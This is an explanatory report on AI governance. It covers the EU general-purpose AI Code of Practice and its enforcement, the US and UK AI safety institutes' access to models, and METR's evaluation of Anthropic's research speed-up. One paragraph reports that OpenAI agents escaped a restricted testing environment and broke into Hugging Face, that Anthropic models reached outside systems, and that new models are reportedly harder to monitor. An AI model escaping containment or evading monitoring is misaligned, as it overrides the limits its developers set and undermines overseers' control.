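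Another demanding commitment concerns who is responsible for systemic risk inside a company. It was Commitment 14 in the second draft and is Commitment 8 in the final code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring how staff manage them, and giving assurance that the arrangements work. Providers must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power.

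### Whether the concessions bought signatures

The chairs had a reason to make concessions even where they disagreed with the providers, because the providers could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist had said that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources" if the main providers didn't sign. The representative thought that officials wanted to give companies just enough to get their signatures.

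On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha (Kroet (2025)). Meta refused to sign, and Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). Meta had attended the workshops, and the text had moved closer to its position on discrimination and copyright, but it made much the same objection as before.

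xAI, which develops Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. This is awkward for the theory that concessions buy adoption, because the copyright chapter had given up a good deal and xAI still rejected it. The safety chapter, with its outside evaluators and internal responsibilities, got the signature.

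As of September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories plus xAI, fewer than the 26 announced a year earlier. The Commission doesn't explain the difference there. The list includes most of the leading Western developers, but not Apple, which was named among the companies invited to the workshops, or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

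These numbers don't show that the concessions were necessary, because signing had other advantages. The Act's duties apply to providers whether or not they sign. For signatories, the Commission promised to focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that they could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Suppose following the code costs a provider 12 million euros a year, and proving compliance in its own way costs 14 million. The provider will sign. If the chairs weaken the code until it costs 10 million, the provider saves 2 million and the EU gains nothing, because the provider would have signed anyway. A concession affects whether a provider signs only if the stricter code would have cost it more than proving compliance in its own way.

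Some providers may have been in that position, and Google's hesitation may have been real. But a company has good reason to threaten not to sign even if it plans to, and the chairs couldn't see its costs. The concessions weren't enough for Meta, and nobody knows which signatories needed them.

### What signatories have done under enforcement

During the first year that the Act's duties for these models applied, the Commission couldn't enforce them. It relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers explained their practices and officials suggested improvements. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that most providers of the most advanced models had signed the code and were implementing it. In July 2026 OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code (Daws,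 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Both statements come from parties that want the code to look successful.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce risks, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who represents model providers before the office, observes that it now expects them to have signed the voluntary code or to comply with its three chapters in another way, so in practice even companies that refused to sign are measured against the code.

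Some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies got questions about copyright. Many had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires, or had published one with little detail. Virkkunen didn't name the companies, so signatories can't be compared with the rest. She said some providers got no request on security because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

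In July 2026 agents from OpenAI, which had signed the code, escaped a restricted testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models from Anthropic, another signatory, also gained access to outside systems. By October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). In November the Commission asked them for more detail about how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

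The incidents happened even though the companies had signed a code with a chapter on such risks. This doesn't show that the chapter was too weak, since a company can fail to follow a strict rule. It may also be unclear which rules applied. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. However, the Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess risks that stem from developing them.

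The same report put the AI Office's safety unit at about 40 people. Its size matters because the most demanding duties rest largely on what providers declare about themselves. In a November open letter, three non-profit groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including figures on computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the Commission has to take the providers' word, like the regulator in Crawford and Sobel's model.

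### Who applies the code and can change it

What a duty to take "appropriate" measures requires depends on how that word is interpreted. Much of that discussion now takes place in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs and most signatories have joined. Its members can comment on draft guidance and exchange views on how to apply the commitments. The taskforce may also gather views from outsiders, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance with General-Purpose AI*, but rights groups and authors don't have seats. The AI Office publishes the list of members and still has to consult the public separately on formal guidance.

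At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the taskforce discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety policies, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. These clauses let a provider go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released one that may be unsafe. The reasoning is that the added danger is small if the dangerous ability is already available elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. The AI Office told the signatories to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Every company in the meeting would benefit from a broad reading of "exceptional", and nobody with the opposite interest took part.

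Other groups have a more general channel, the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which advises on the Act as a whole. Campaigners had complained about the forum's absence earlier in 2026. It held its second meeting on 16 November and was still choosing its topics. Its members elected one co-chair from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, and one from Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company.

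The AI Office will review the code at least every two years and can propose changes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that signatories will be invited to sign any new text and can withdraw at any time. The large providers therefore still have leverage. If the office wanted to put discrimination back on the main list, it would have to consider whether Google or Microsoft might decline to sign the new version. The office's enforcement powers make that threat less serious than in 2025, because a company that leaves the code must still satisfy the same officials under the same law.

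### The Ombudsman's inquiry into the code and the Act

The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development, but the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argued that an exemption for missing data made this binding duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). For example, a developer that trained a model on rented computers might say that the cloud company never supplied the figures.

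He first asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could not amend the code and could only judge whether it was adequate as a whole. If that is right, the chairs had considerable power over details. The Commission had to accept or reject their whole text weeks before the Act's duties began, and few officials would have rejected a three-chapter code over one line about electricity. The Commission has more control over technical standards, which it can review one by one.

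Teresa Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that she asked the Commission to answer Lagodinsky's concerns about energy, explain why it couldn't assess individual parts of the code, and say how it would decide whether to give the code general validity across the EU. She requested a first meeting by 20 March.

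Signing the code can't legally cancel a duty in the Act, and the chairs wrote in the second draft that following the code was not conclusive evidence of compliance. But the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code, so a duty missing from the code may go unchecked. Nothing published so far indicates who asked for the energy exemption, or whether anyone did. In The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*, Anjinho included the case among her office's ongoing inquiries, and she doesn't appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026.

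## AI safety institutes that depend on companies for access

The American and British AI safety institutes can test an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access, and the developer can stop doing so. The European Commission, by contrast, can now require providers to let it test their models.

Only the companies that supply the models and the governments that employ the testers could shape what the institutes do, because no one else has a seat. Governments have changed the institutes more visibly than companies have, though critics of industry influence tend to focus on the companies.

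### What the two institutes are for

The American institute belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The institute began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In September 2026 President Trump ordered a switch from the term "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", as Leong (2026) reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. By late October the institute had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

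The first change of name came with a new mandate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the institute the industry's main government contact for testing. He told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, to assess foreign rivals' models, and to guard against foreign rules that burden American companies. That last task is odd for a testing body because it makes the institute partly an advocate for the companies it tests.

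The institute's leadership has also been unsettled. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that Chris Fall would be the new director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November the institute had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When it was renamed in February 2025, ministers said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, including weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The government has published short, non-binding memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that list areas of cooperation.

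### How they get models to test

Leading AI companies agreed at a summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models, but Politico reported the following April that most had still not given the British institute access before release. Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI and published reports naming the models.

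The American institute works through agreements with individual companies. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partners, OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes evaluations before release and "targeted research", and reports that the government renegotiated the earlier agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The terms therefore depend on the government of the day as well as on the companies. Because the parties have not released the full agreements, outsiders can't tell how long testers get, or what happens if a company wants to release a model before testing is finished.

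An executive order of June 2026 set up a second, more secretive channel for cyber risks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that security agencies write a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet its threshold. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, receive them. The Federation objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes.

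The White House finalised its voluntary AI safety tests in August. It invited Anthropic to a meeting about them but did not immediately say what they would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

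All these arrangements centre on a model's release, which may be too late. METR, a non-profit evaluator, argued in January 2025 that testing before release is inadequate because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. The Hugging Face break-in happened during OpenAI's own testing, so an agreement that gave a government the finished model a month before launch would have done little about it.

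### The American institute's consortium

Outside groups have had one organised way to contribute to the American institute's work, a consortium that NIST launched in February 2024 with more than 200 members. They included the largest AI developers, companies that use AI, universities, state and local governments, and civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

To join, an organisation signed a cooperative research agreement with NIST and offered resources such as expertise, models, data or meeting space. Membership therefore mostly required staff time, which a large developer can spare more easily than a small charity. Members worked in groups on subjects such as evaluating capabilities, marking AI-generated content, and red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

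Members could suggest tests and hear early what NIST was planning. They had no vote, and NIST's staff wrote the guidance. Their role was somewhere between commenting and drafting.

The government could also rewrite the terms. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had sent members a new agreement that dropped the earlier references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. Civil society groups remained members, but some of the work they had joined to do was no longer on the agenda.

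Companies can also make separate research agreements. Scale AI, which builds tests and training data, signed one in February 2025. According to FedScoop, the agreement's first product was a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could help someone make either a useful or a harmful substance. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. Scale does business with AI developers, yet the results of the government test it helped write made their safeguards look poor. Scale says the government chose the subject.

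### What changed between two drafts of guidance

The institute's guidance on misuse is a rare case where what outsiders asked for can be compared with what the institute wrote. In July 2024 it published a draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), which advised developers on how to stop people from using their models to cause serious harm. It published a second draft in January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented.

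METR asked for more on how to make safeguards robust and on capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. If a model solves 20 percent of hacking problems when testers simply ask, but 60 percent when they give it software tools and several attempts, a developer that reports only the first figure badly underestimates the risk.

The second draft added an appendix on methods for measuring misuse risk, and others on chemical, biological and cyber risks. These additions brought the draft closer to what METR wanted on evaluation, but the institute had spent part of the autumn testing models and may have seen the need on its own.

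Other changes suited developers. The second draft put more emphasis on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. The same idea is behind the safety-policy clauses that the AI Office told signatories of the EU code to use sparingly. Other revisions were meant to make the advice workable for developers that let anyone download their models. Supporters of open models had long argued for both changes. The marginal-risk approach is sensible if developers compare a model with a textbook, but much more permissive if they compare it with a rival's unsafe model.

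The guidance became more detailed for evaluators and more flexible for developers. NIST's summary of the changes did not credit individual commenters, so readers can't tell from the drafts whose request had more influence. The guidance was also voluntary, which gave companies less reason to fight over it than over a harmonised standard.

The institute has continued to ask for public comment through its changes of name. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help a model gives a user, so the subject is close to one the 2024 draft covered.

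### The international network

The institutes also work together through a network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India were not among them, although China has many of the best models that anyone can download. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the network's name and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

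The members run joint tests, for example on how well safeguards work in different languages, and publish reports on the methods and results. Researchers can learn a good deal from these reports. Outsiders have no seat comparable to an observer's at the Council of Europe, though companies and non-profit groups have attended some events by invitation. Outsiders can read what the network agrees to publish but can't follow how the members reached agreement.

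Kenya's membership lets its government learn methods and raise local problems, but it doesn't oblige any American company to give Kenya access to a model.

### Companies or governments

When the institutes choose what to test and what to leave out, they may be trying not to upset companies that could withdraw access, or they may be doing what their governments want.

Depending on companies for access can influence an institute even if no company threatens to withdraw it. Suppose a company gains reputation worth $10 million when a government tests its model, and a critical report costs it $30 million. The company will take part as long as it expects less than a third of reports to be critical. An institute that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to issue critical reports less often than that.

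Britain's experience before late 2024 supports this explanation. The government wanted to test models and had the staff to do it, but the companies decided when it could start. In May 2024 the institute published results for five leading models under colour names such as Red and Purple. Readers learned that all five had weak safeguards, but not which companies had made them. The institute had its own reasons for caution, but anonymity also protected the companies.

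Dependence doesn't explain the 2025 changes nearly as well. There is no public evidence that a company threatened to withhold models unless the institutes stopped working on bias. Both governments announced the new priorities themselves, and the American changes followed an election. Many companies probably welcomed a narrower mandate, but that isn't evidence that they caused it. The case for capture would fail the third of Carpenter and Moss's tests.

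Some evidence fits both explanations. In September 2025 the American institute published a long, critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download these models, so the institute needed no permission to test them and had no access to lose. The administration had also told it to look for flaws in Chinese systems. An equally critical report on an American model that anyone can download would be a better test, because the developer could not block the testing and only the government would have a reason to discourage it.

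The secrecy in 2026 seems to come more from governments. Officials classified the cyber benchmark and did not publish the framework. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that tests under the new agreements take place in classified environments. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public list of hacking tests would help attackers, as well as developers who wanted to train their models for the test. But it also means that an institute could find a serious problem and the public might never hear of it.

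Companies seem to have more control than governments over whether and when the institutes see a model, while governments have more control over which risks the institutes consider and, increasingly, what anyone else learns.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work helps to separate the two explanations because METR depends on companies for access but isn't a government body and takes no instructions from a minister. It raised commitments of around 71 million dollars in the six months to August 2026, so it also doesn't depend on companies for money in the ordinary sense.

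From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

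METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark behind the estimate showed a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

The critical finding concerned Anthropic's public risk report from August, which said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed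 the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

Anthropic had published its general terms in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promised METR "employee-like access" and said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. An earlier METR review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had worked under older terms:

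| | Review of 20 October | Assessment of 5 November |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The terms improved, but the public saw a smaller share of the evidence. This is understandable, since a team that has seen training data and forecasts could reveal more secrets than a reviewer who has read one report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is real, because publishing ways to speed up AI research would worsen the problem METR was studying. Anthropic would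 also want to keep the same information from competitors.

The case for voluntary access is stronger than critics might expect. METR saw data that no American law required Anthropic to share, and published a conclusion that embarrassed the company. METR (2026) had also embarrassed Anthropic in May by finding that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and Anthropic still gave METR access again. METR could also say openly that Anthropic had removed evidence, so readers knew that something was missing.

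But Anthropic decided the limits. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. That check would have been relevant to judging whether its spending matches its statements about safety. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. One team member also received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and METR had a colleague review that person's work. METR handled this carefully, but the problem will recur because AI companies want to hire the people best able to evaluate them.

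The redactions matter more here than in a financial audit, because an auditor can keep a client's records confidential and still report against established accounting rules. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. She works at METR, so she is arguing against a role that would give her own organisation more authority. METR's staff disclosed the uncertainty in their estimate, but other researchers can't examine the redacted evidence to reach their own.

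One cooperative company is also weak evidence of how others would behave. A developer that expected a damaging report could refuse access, and there would be no report to check for redactions.

### What compulsory access would change

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the government block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The draft had one Republican backer and was not law as of early December 2026.

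Compelling companies to give evaluators access would change what happens to a company that refuses. In the earlier example, a company that was certain to receive a critical report would lose 20 million dollars by taking part, so it would refuse. If the penalty for refusing were 50 million dollars, it would take part. The evaluators could then criticise every company they visited without losing access.

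It would also make redaction less damaging, because a government evaluator could keep a company's secrets from its competitors and still show them to a regulator with the power to act. Congress might get some of the redacted information without a new law. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see METR's full report.

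Companies would probably become less candid, though. Engineers who talk freely to a non-profit evaluator may bring a lawyer to a meeting with a regulator, especially since the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Evaluators also can't request a document they don't know exists, so placing them inside a company, where they can overhear a problem or ask a follow-up question, could be more useful than giving them a legal right to request files.

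Working at an AI company every day would also expose evaluators to cultural capture. The American nuclear regulator has long stationed inspectors at power plants, and it limits how many years they can spend at one site partly for this reason. AI evaluators might need a similar limit, and a waiting period before taking a job at a company they had inspected.

The draft would do much less to limit how governments direct evaluators. Its new regulator would sit in the Commerce Department, which already runs CAISI and rewrote that institute's mandate in 2025. A future secretary could tell evaluators inside every company to ignore a risk, and compulsory access would leave less need for groups like METR to look for it. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres as outside assessors for the cyber tests, because they don't rely on developers' money. But the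 government funds these centres, so they would be a better check on companies than on officials.

Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, and until then evaluators would still need the companies' permission. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, those 18 months would bring as much progress as three years used to. Access alone would not settle who may publish evaluators' conclusions, so Congress would have to decide that separately, for example by letting evaluators release them without the consent of either the company or the department.
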